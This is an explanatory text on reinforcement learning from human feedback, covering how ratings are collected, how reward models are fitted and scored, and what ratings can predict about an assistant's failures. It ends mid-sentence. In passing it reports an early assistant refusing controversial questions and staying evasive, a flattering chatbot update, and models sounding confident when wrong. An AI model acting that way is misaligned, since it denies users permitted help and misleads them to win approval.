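# Human feedback as data for predicting AI behaviour and for reinforcement learning from human preferences

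## What human ratings can be used to predict

Human feedback means any recorded human judgement of an AI system's output, such as a choice between two replies, a score out of five, a label for a broken rule, a written comment or a thumbs-down. Chatbot developers collect many such judgements and use them mostly for training. One model learns to predict how people would judge an output, and a second model learns to produce outputs that the first one scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The same judgements might also help people foresee where an AI system will go wrong, though how well depends on exactly what they try to predict.

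A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and the resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022),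 the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, attributes this kind of problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token on a web page, it argues, is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, training shifts the system towards actions that bring more reward. The system's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. In Lambert's example, a thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and after enough episodes it learns, roughly, to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it. For a language model, the situation is the user's request and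 the action is the complete reply. The policy is the model itself, because it assigns probabilities to possible replies.

### Why some rewards need a human judge

The thermostat's reward takes one line of code. Some of what people want from language models is nearly as easy to score, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the right one, and developers now do a large and growing share of their reinforcement learning with such checks. But *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper about a chatbot named Sparrow, points out that for many systems in use no program computes the objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the point earlier with the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The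 reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors, and nobody knows how to write it. A rough substitute often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Poems are even harder to score. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and no fact about the world determines which poem is better.

People can often judge things they could not do themselves. Someone who has no idea how to steer a many-jointed robot can tell whether it has done a backflip. But reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a model to a modest number of human judgements and used its scores as the reward. A model of this kind, called a reward model, gives an output a score meant to predict how people would judge it. Prediction was thus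 part of the method from early on, and in their 2017 paper they explicitly interpreted the reward function as a predictor of human preferences.

### Three predictions about one assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its customer-service assistant. A customer asks for a refund because a kettle they bought forty days ago has cracked. The shop's policy allows refunds for thirty days and free replacement of faulty goods for a year. The assistant drafts two replies. One apologises warmly and promises a refund, and the other explains drily that a replacement is on its way. In this example, a failure is a reply that contradicts the returns policy, so only the warm reply is a failure.

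The shop might want to predict how people will judge a finished reply. Ratings are well suited to this because they record such judgments. But raters who don't have the returns policy in front of them may well choose the warm reply even if it is wrong about the refund, and a reward model that correctly predicts their choice will then score the wrong reply higher. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicts which output their labelers would prefer, and they describe the result as matching the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those labelers and the researchers. Lambert adds that the winner of a comparison need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the alternative and they may both be wrong.

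Asking raters a narrower question can measure a particular failure more directly. Glaese and colleagues had raters consider one rule at a time, such as a ban on offering financial advice, and trained a model to predict whether a rater would say that the chatbot, Sparrow, had broken the rule. A shop could do the same to test whether its chatbot follows the returns policy. Raters will still disagree, and in that study they often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

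Customers' own reactions are cheaper to collect than raters' verdicts but harder to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a method for scoring them, which it also applies to a customer-service benchmark. A model first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Clear verdicts get a score from 100 for exactly right down to 0 for wrong, while thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence get no score. Customers also react only to the reply they receive, so there are no real reactions to discarded drafts. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict the user's reaction to each of its drafts. For the discarded ones, it has to ask a simulated user, after the conversation, how they would have replied.

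*Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) argues that a predictor must detect omissions, unsupported claims and mismatches with what the user wanted to forecast dissatisfaction reliably. It proposes using such a predictor to screen changes to an assistant, so that customers meet only the final candidate. The argument seems right for faults that the customer can see. But a customer who is falsely promised a refund for a kettle will be delighted at first and unhappy three weeks later, and a record of immediate reactions will include only the first response.

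Next, the shop might want to predict whether the assistant will fail on a request it has not yet answered, so that a member of staff can take the request instead. This prediction relies on the request and the assistant's record on similar ones. If the assistant has contradicted the policy in eleven of the last fourteen questions about faulty goods, a member of staff should answer the question about the kettle. Building this record requires judgments of individual replies. Rule-violation labels are much better for this than comparisons, the standard form of feedback in RLHF, because a comparison shows only which of two replies was better, not whether either was acceptable. The record also becomes outdated whenever the shop changes the assistant.

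Finally, the shop may plan to train its next assistant on its raters' choices and want to predict what tendencies the new model will acquire. For example, if the raters keep choosing replies that promise refunds, the model might promise refunds to everyone. Anthropic saw a similar effect in the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which was trained on crowdworkers' comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that this assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. Lambert similarly attributes chatbots' wordiness to raters, who work quickly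 and find long answers thorough, and to training on average preferences, which passes that taste on to the model.

Both explanations came after the behaviour had been observed. Someone who read Anthropic's comparisons before training might have noticed that raters preferred evasive replies, but might not have foreseen that the model would stay evasive after the harmful request had passed. Even a reward model that predicts every rater's choice perfectly doesn't solve this problem, because it will reward refund promises exactly as much as the raters liked them.

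### Before the output or after it

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, offer a notation that makes these differences exact. Write *i* for the instance (here the customer's request), *s* for the system, *u* for the user and *o* for the output. *V*, for validity, is whatever outcome one cares about, such as correctness, safety or the user's satisfaction. In the shop, let *V* = 1 if the reply agrees with the returns policy and 0 if it doesn't. An anticipative predictor works before the system runs, and estimates

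p̂(V | i, s, u),

the probability of each value of *V* given the request, the system and the user. The hat marks an estimate of the true probability *p*. A reactive predictor also sees the output, and estimates

p̂(V | i, o, s, u).

A reactive prediction, made after the assistant has produced its output, can still come in time to prevent harm, because a filter can read the reply and hold it back before the customer sees it. Zhou and colleagues consider prediction easier once the output exists, especially for safety, but running the system first costs money. And if the assistant can issue refunds itself, the output may already have done the damage by the time the filter reads it.

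The two probabilities are related by the ordinary rules of probability:

p(V | i, s, u) = Σₒ p(o | i, s, u) · p(V | i, o, s, u).

The chance of success before the system answers is the average of the chances of success after each answer it might give, weighted by how likely each answer is. If the assistant follows the policy in seven out of ten replies to the kettle request, the best possible anticipative forecast is 0.7. A reactive predictor that reads the reply can correctly forecast 1 or 0 every time if it knows the policy, but reading the reply may help it very little if it doesn't.

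Zhou and colleagues remark that developers often use human feedback to build reactive predictors "through reinforcement learning (RLHF) or other techniques". This wording merges two steps, since the reward model is the predictor and developers then use it in reinforcement learning. But the five works they cite support the remark. Christiano and colleagues score short clips of behaviour in video games and simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues score replies to written instructions, and Glaese and colleagues have separate models for preferences and for rule violations. The other two are the Anthropic papers, of which *Constitutional AI* is a partial exception because its reward model learned helpfulness from human labels but harmlessness from labels that another AI model produced. All these predictors need to see the behaviour they score. At least where people have judged single outputs, developers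 can also use the data to train an anticipative predictor, by removing the replies and keeping the requests and verdicts. The predictability literature calls this kind of predictor an assessor.

Forecasting what a model will learn from ratings also fits the notation, but the system *s* doesn't exist yet, so the predictor has to work from a description of it. Zhou and colleagues call this property hypotheticality. Their main example is forecasting a planned model's performance from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, which can be given as a few numbers. The shop would have to describe its next assistant partly by the ratings used to train it, and it is much less clear how to do that.

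The larger argument of *Predictable artificial intelligence* is that developers should give predictability priority over performance. The paper imagines six self-driving cars, all with the same expected validity of 62.5 per cent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two follow no simple pattern. A passenger can use the first car safely by avoiding winding roads. To measure the difference, the paper defines the unpredictability of a system as

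ℚ = min over p̂ in F of E[ S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v) ],

where *F* is a family of predictors that one can afford to build, *S* is a penalty for the gap between the forecast and the actual outcome *v*, and E is the average over requests, systems and users. A system is unpredictable, on this definition, relative to a family: a car that baffles a formula with one input may be easy for a formula with two. An obvious objection is that a system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero. Zhou and colleagues grant this and treat the matter as a trade-off, in which one might, for instance, use the system only where its predicted chance of success clears a threshold. For the shop that seems sensible. An assistant that fails on every refund and nothing else is easier to live with than one whose equally frequent failures turn up anywhere.

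### Scoring a predictor

The penalty *S* is often the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means the expected penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability. In the kettle request, where the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.25. The 0.21 is due to randomness in the assistant, and no anticipative predictor can have a lower expected score.

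Two other measures, AUC and calibration, assess different qualities of a predictor. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case (here a success) above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 per cent of requests with a forecast of 0.7 should succeed. Here are three invented predictors on four requests, two of which the assistant handles correctly.

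| Request | Outcome | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Track a parcel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Replace a cracked kettle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Refund a split payment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| **AUC** | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Predictor C's Brier score is (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.175. Its AUC is 3/4 = 0.75, because it gives the success a higher probability than the failure in three of the four possible pairs. It ranks one pair wrongly, giving the kettle (a failure) 0.7 and the parcel (a success) 0.6.

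Predictor A is perfectly calibrated on these cases, since it forecasts 0.5 for each and half of them succeed, but it doesn't help a shop decide which requests to hand to staff. Predictor B ranks every success above every failure but has the worst Brier score of the three. The requests it gave 0.8 all failed, so a shop that handed staff every request with a forecast below 0.8 would hand over none. Four cases can't show whether Predictor C is calibrated, because each of its forecasts occurs only once.

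A Brier score also needs a baseline. If an assistant succeeds on 95 per cent of requests, a predictor that gives a probability of 0.95 for every request has a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent, but an AUC of only 0.5.

Which measure matters depends on the task. Picking the better of two drafts requires only a correct ranking, but handing over every request below some probability of success requires calibration. Reward models that learn from comparisons are suited to ranking. As Christiano and colleagues note, comparisons don't determine where the rewards sit on the scale. Adding five to every score would leave the model's predicted choices unchanged. A score of 2.3 for the warm reply about the kettle therefore doesn't show, by itself, how likely the customer is to be content with the reply or whether it follows the returns policy. Finding that out requires checking the scores against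 verdicts on single replies.

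## How human ratings are collected

How a developer collects ratings determines whether it has verdicts on single replies to check a reward model against. The standard historical cases are two collections from 2022, the rankings that OpenAI gathered for InstructGPT and the helpful-and-harmless comparisons that Anthropic gathered for its assistant. Recent practice is harder to study because companies rarely publish it. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that as of 2026 no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series comes closest, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its newest comparisons, about 40,000 of them, in detail.

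### Choosing requests and sampling outputs

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their requests from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, with a limit of 200 per customer. Raters wrote the first requests themselves, because people rarely typed instructions into even older models, which didn't follow them. The team used about 33,000 requests to train the reward model, and at least 96 per cent of the whole dataset was in English.

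The raters were strangers to these customers and had to guess what each one wanted. Bai, Jones and colleagues instead had raters hold their own conversations with Anthropic's model. At each turn the rater saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from it. This removes the guesswork but may add a bias, since people might favour a reply that agrees with what they have just written. Lambert leaves open whether the person who writes a request should also judge the replies.

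For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's team drew on WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. It told raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, requests for unsafe content, and anything that needed knowledge from after July 2024. Each rule is reasonable, but together they exclude many of the requests where a wrong answer would do the most harm, so a reward model trained on the data has to extrapolate to them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect a similar gap in InstructGPT's training data. The model sometimes treated a false premise in a question as true, and few of the training requests contained one.

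A model then answers each request at least twice. Developers usually want these outputs to come from the current version of the model they are training, or from a closely related one, which Lambert calls "on-policy" data. The reward model will have to score that model's outputs, and models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes. The data also becomes less useful as training changes the model. Suppose the shop's raters compared drafts from an old assistant that often got the returns policy wrong. A reward model could learn from those comparisons to distinguish correct answers about refunds from incorrect ones. If the new assistant nearly always gets refunds right, and its drafts differ in whether they mention the deadline for claiming a replacement, the old comparisons may not help at all.

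Bai and colleagues collected their data in three batches. The first had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of replies from their starting model. The second had 52,000, and for these the model usually wrote 16 replies and an early reward model picked which to show raters. The last 22,000 compared replies from models already trained on the feedback, which the team replaced roughly every week for five weeks. They did this after finding that reward models were less accurate when both replies scored highly, partly because the data contained few replies that good.

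They also give an example of how their reward models handle text unlike their training data. Researchers wrote two replies by hand to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admits ignorance, and the other gives a thorough, confident explanation with errors in it. The reward models strongly preferred the second. The team suggests that the models made this mistake because they had been trained only on text that language models wrote.

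The rated outputs evidently don't have to come from the model being trained. The outputs in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models, none of them from the Llama family, yet Wang and colleagues used the resulting reward model to train Llama 3.3 70B and raised its score from 8.29 to 9.24 on a ten-point benchmark that GPT-4 Turbo grades. Fresh comparisons of Llama's own outputs might have raised the score further.

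### Instructing the raters

OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions for raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room. While collecting training data for the reward model, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for looser checking. The researchers told raters that lying isn't helpful, but raters still often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of its two replies. This task was designed to move conversations towards worse behaviour, and the team later concluded that this had made it harder to train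 a model that was both helpful and harmless.

The instructions given to raters can affect what a reward model can predict. HelpSteer3's raters had to consider comments and style as well as correctness when judging code. A reward model trained only on their code preferences picked the correct program 54.8 per cent of the time on JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50. A model trained on all the English data, including general and scientific requests, reached 66.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that the style instructions caused the lower score, since JudgeBench measures only correctness. In 2023, Casper, Davies and colleagues knew of no public work on how the framing of instructions affects ratings (*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

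### What each format records and loses

The table shows what raters might record in different formats about the two replies to the customer with the cracked kettle. The warm reply wrongly promises a refund.

| Format | What it might record | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | The warm reply is better | Whether either reply is acceptable |
| Ranking of several replies | The warm reply is first of five, the dry one second | The size of the gaps, and whether any reply is acceptable |
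| Score for each reply | Warm 6 out of 7, dry 5 | The reason, and a common scale, since raters use numbers differently |
| Written comment | The warm reply is friendly but ignores the thirty-day limit | A number to train on, until somebody converts the text |
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs up for the warm reply | The view of every customer who doesn't click |
| Rephrased request | The customer asks about the refund again | Whether the reply was wrong or the first request was unclear |
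| Complaint in the next message | The customer points out that the website says thirty days | Faults that the customer hasn't noticed |

Comparisons are the usual choice for training. Raters often record how strongly they prefer one reply, but developers may not use that information. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and treated all the others alike. HelpSteer3's raters chose from six strengths of preference, ranging from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better", and a seventh option for when neither reply was valid. Wang and colleagues then removed every comparison for which any rater had picked the seventh option. This is reasonable for learning which of two replies is better, but anyone who wants to predict failures loses the only answer on the scale that recorded a failure of both replies.

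Ranking several outputs yields more comparisons than judging them in pairs, for the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine outputs at once, and a ranking of nine implies 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each output appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples. The team solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one ranking together during training.

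Before ranking the outputs, OpenAI's raters also scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. The yes-or-no answers are more useful for predicting failures, because each is a judgment of a single output and an assessor could be trained on them directly. Some questions proved too hard to answer. The team dropped the one about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use it.

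Scores can be given to one reply at a time, which is an advantage if raters use the scale in the same way. HelpSteer3's preference strengths suggest that they may not. Raters hired through Scale AI mostly said that one reply was "better", while the multilingual raters, hired through Translated, gave hedged answers much more often. Wang and colleagues think the two companies may have trained their raters differently, but the multilingual requests may also have been easier, making the replies closer in quality.

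Written comments can identify which part of a long reply is wrong, which a single score can't, but they take much more labour to use than votes. For the feedback part of the same project, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, asked three to five raters to write 50 to 250 words about each reply, beginning with a fixed phrase that rated its helpfulness. Raters who gave the same overall rating often noticed different problems. A second group of people then edited replies to fix the problems described in the comments. At first, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought best, which tended to shorten the reply, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. The team had some of this work redone and used the bad edits as examples of what to avoid.

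### Learning from what users write next

Companies can collect feedback from the users of deployed chatbots without hiring raters. Users can rate a single reply with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but only some of them do. OpenAI partly blamed these ratings for a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The user's next message is a much larger source of feedback. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from these messages alone, without any comparisons between replies.

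Researchers began with 10,000 exchanges from WildChat and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, classify each user's next message. About 82 per cent of these messages expressed no opinion of the previous reply, and 17 per cent were negative. Only 1 per cent were positive, because satisfied users mostly move on to their next request.

For the full dataset, the language model sorted messages into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement, explicit satisfaction and a neutral class for anything unclear. Counting relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement is debatable, since people also ask them when an answer is incomplete. The team then moved about 12,000 neutral cases into the positive group because they were close in topic and position to a message that expressed approval. It checked this step on 20 cases, 18 of which supported it. The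 team also looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels. After discarding the remaining neutral cases, it had 186,000 replies, each with a grade *y* from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

The reward model estimates three probabilities for each reply *x*: that its grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x),

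which is the expected grade. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, a reply scores 2.6. Unlike the scores of a model trained on comparisons, this number has a fixed meaning.

Peng and colleagues compared two sizes of their model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with eight reward models trained in the usual way. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the better of two replies. RM-Bench has three levels, including Easy, where the longer or more heavily formatted reply is the right one, and Hard, where it is the wrong one.

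| Benchmark (per cent) | WildReward, 8 billion | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

Peng and colleagues call WildReward comparable or superior to conventional models, which is fair for a small model whose labels cost so little. Its clearest gain is on RM-Bench Hard. They explain this by saying that real users complain about long, wrong answers, so the model learns not to score answers higher for being long. That may be right, but WildReward is also built on Qwen3, a newer base model than its rivals use. HelpSteer3's multilingual reward model, trained on comparisons by paid raters, scores higher on the same test, at 80.0, though it is much larger, at 70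 billion parameters.

The 572 corrected refusals made up only about 0.3 per cent of the data but had a large effect. Without them, the smaller WildReward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 28.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 90.4 per cent when they were included. Leaving them out also raised its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent. Raw user reactions apparently teach a model that refusing is almost always wrong, and a few hundred labels were enough to reverse that. This reliance on the cleaning step is worrying because it might have missed other errors of the same kind.

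WildReward was also tested on judging single replies. On 948 new exchanges, it separated the replies that users accepted from those they rejected with a higher AUC than models trained on comparisons. However, the test labels were produced by the same procedure as its training labels, which gives WildReward an advantage. When training sets were the same size, drawing the data from ten times as many users gave a better model. Training Llama 3.1 8B with WildReward's scores raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for an older reward model, ArmoRM.

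### Checking quality and measuring agreement

Buyers receive paid ratings in batches and expect to discard some of the ratings. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with more ratings wasted in the early batches while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

OpenAI screened its raters by having candidates flag sensitive text, rank outputs and write replies to delicate requests. It hired about 40 people who did well, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement with the researchers' own labels. To save money, it had only one person rate most comparisons. Where it measured agreement, these raters agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent of the time. Screening for agreement with researchers evidently doesn't guarantee more agreement among raters, since a second, unscreened group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3 per cent of the time.

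Anthropic's researchers spot-checked raters' writing, assuming that people who held interesting conversations would also be good judges. They later judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters about 63 per cent of the time, which they called poor. They had also tried having raters review one another, but people who brought up difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, so rewarding agreement would have pushed raters towards easier subjects.

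HelpSteer3 reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect, and the weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 73 per cent, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after cleaning the data. Each comparison had three to five raters. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart. If five raters give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first reply, the cleaned record holds only 1, 2 and 2. These average to a clear preference for the second reply, although two of the five raters preferred the first. The filter removes honest disagreement as well as careless answers, and the kappa doesn't measure how much there was of each.

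### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Agreement between raters limits how well any model can predict them. Take one comparison, and let *p* be the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool prefers the first reply. Let d = |2p − 1| measure how one-sided opinion is, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Two raters who judge independently agree if both choose the first reply or both choose the second, which has probability

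p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²) / 2.

Averaged over all comparisons, this is the measured agreement *a*. Hence E[d²] = 2a − 1, where E is the average.

A predictor can do no better than to name the more popular reply every time. It is then right with probability (1 + d) / 2 on one comparison, and (1 + E[d]) / 2 on average. Since the average of *d* can't exceed the square root of the average of d²,

best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

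When *a* = 0.73, the best predictor's accuracy is at most about 84 per cent. It is also at least *a*, because *d* lies between 0 and 1 and so is never smaller than *d*². The best predictor would reach 84 per cent only if every comparison split the raters 84 to 16. If raters were unanimous on 46 per cent of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, its accuracy would be 73 per cent.

OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and the choices of other raters 69.6 per cent of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. It also means that a perfect model of these raters might have been about eleven points more accurate or hardly more accurate at all, and we can't tell which from the raters' rate of agreement alone.

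The derivation assumes that the predictor doesn't know who is rating and that raters have to pick a side. A predictor that had each rater's history could exceed the ceiling, and OpenAI's raters could declare a tie. Anthropic's 63 per cent can't go into the formula because it measures agreement between raters and researchers, and raters could agree perfectly among themselves and still disagree with researchers. The ceiling also applies only to predicting one person's choice. A model might predict the majority vote of a hundred raters far more accurately, though the majority can still be wrong about the returns policy.

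### Whose judgements these are

Of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Anthropic's raters came mainly from the United States. Of the 28 regular raters who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. When Anthropic first chose which raters to keep, about 20 people had produced some 80 per cent of the data. HelpSteer3 had far more raters, over 6,400 from 77 countries and regions, but Americans and Britons made up about three quarters of those who judged general requests. Its multilingual part covers 13 languages, but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili.

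Feedback from users doesn't represent everyone, since it leaves out people who don't use chatbots, and WildReward covers only English and Chinese. Ouyang and colleagues point out that some people affected by a model never use it, and that when a text concerns a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group might deserve more weight. Filters that remove outlying ratings, like HelpSteer3's, do the opposite if the outlier is the one rater who sees a problem.

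Casper and colleagues describe hiring raters who agree with researchers as a selection effect. They also cite findings that ChatGPT became more politically biased after RLHF, although the cause remains unclear. The raters' backgrounds may not explain the change, since many other choices also shape the data.

### Length, tone and confidence

Raters who can't easily check an answer have to judge it by other features. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also report that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can raise their ratings. Paying raters per item makes the problem worse because it rewards speed. Lambert's list of known biases includes preferences for long answers, flattery, attractive formatting and a strong opening, which affects how raters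 judge the rest of the answer.

HelpSteer3 reports the effect of length on reward models, not on the raters themselves. The model trained on English data preferred a short correct reply to a short incorrect one 84.6 per cent of the time, but to a long incorrect one only 59.8 per cent of the time. For the multilingual model, the rate fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent. The English model must have learned to value length from something in its ratings. The raters may have been swayed by length, but the longer replies in their data may also have been better on the whole, in which case the raters judged well and the model wrongly learned to value length itself. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would need to have people rate the same content at different lengths.

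### How far AI has replaced human raters

Some developers have a language model rate outputs instead of people. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in 2022, and by 2023 two widely used public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, relied on GPT-4's judgements. Such ratings are cheap, but they reproduce the judge's errors, and GPT-4 is known to favour its own replies and those of models trained to resemble it. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to rate outputs, despite having the strongest models.

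Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. Teams new to RLHF often skip human data altogether, and much of the remaining human work has shifted to writing requests and to tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some data also combines human and AI work. People wrote every message used to build WildReward, but a language model interpreted nearly all of them. NVIDIA banned its raters from using chatbots, and both of its vendors took measures to enforce the ban. Casper and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that people paid for this kind of work were increasingly passing it on to chatbots.

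## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

Raters' comparisons record choices, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every output. To get from one to the other, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every reply has a positive strength, and raters choose between two replies in proportion to their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters pick A three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the reward model outputs a score *r* and the strength is eʳ, which is always positive. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

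P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The second step divides the top and bottom by exp(r_A). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

The same formula follows from a simple model of choice that *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) takes from economics. A rater perceives each reply's worth as its score plus a random error, and picks the reply that seems better. A wins if B's error minus A's error is less than r_A − r_B. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability that A wins is σ(r_A − r_B). Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the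 gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a reward model gives the warm reply about the cracked kettle a score of 2 and the dry one a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) = 0.731, so the model predicts that 73.1 per cent of raters will prefer the warm reply. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the rater picks the warm reply and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the rater picks the dry one.

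Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Each comparison widens or narrows the gap between the two scores, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make. A vote for the warm reply widens the gap with a strength of 0.269, and a vote for the dry one narrows it with a strength of 0.731. These effects cancel if 73.1 per cent of raters choose the warm reply. If eight out of ten raters chose it, the gap would settle at ln 4, or about 1.39. But most comparisons have only one rater, so there are no opposing votes to limit the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Conflicting choices on similar pairs keep the gaps moderate, as does regularisation, an extra penalty on large parameters.

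Raters also make mistakes, even when one output is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. In the kettle example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. The adjustment matters more when the scores are far apart. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives a rater about a 1 in 22,000 chance of choosing the lower-scored reply, and the loss is 10 when a rater does choose it. With the adjustment, no choice has a probability below 5 per cent and no loss exceeds 3, so one careless click can't distort the scores much.

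Giving each reply a single score is a strong assumption, because the gaps between scores must add up. If 73.1 per cent of raters prefer A to B and the same share prefer B to C, each gap is 1, and the model must predict that σ(2) = 88.1 per cent prefer A to C. Real raters might choose A over B for its tone, B over C for its accuracy and C over A because C is shorter. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can fit comparison data exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. It also finds that when they don't, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that raters would reach with careful attention. A good fit doesn't prove that raters judged carefully, because Bradley–Terry scores can also represent a consistent habit, such as favouring familiar formats.

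### Scores without a zero

Because only the difference between scores matters, 12 and 11 would give the kettle replies the same prediction of 0.731 as 2 and 1. For any constant *c*,

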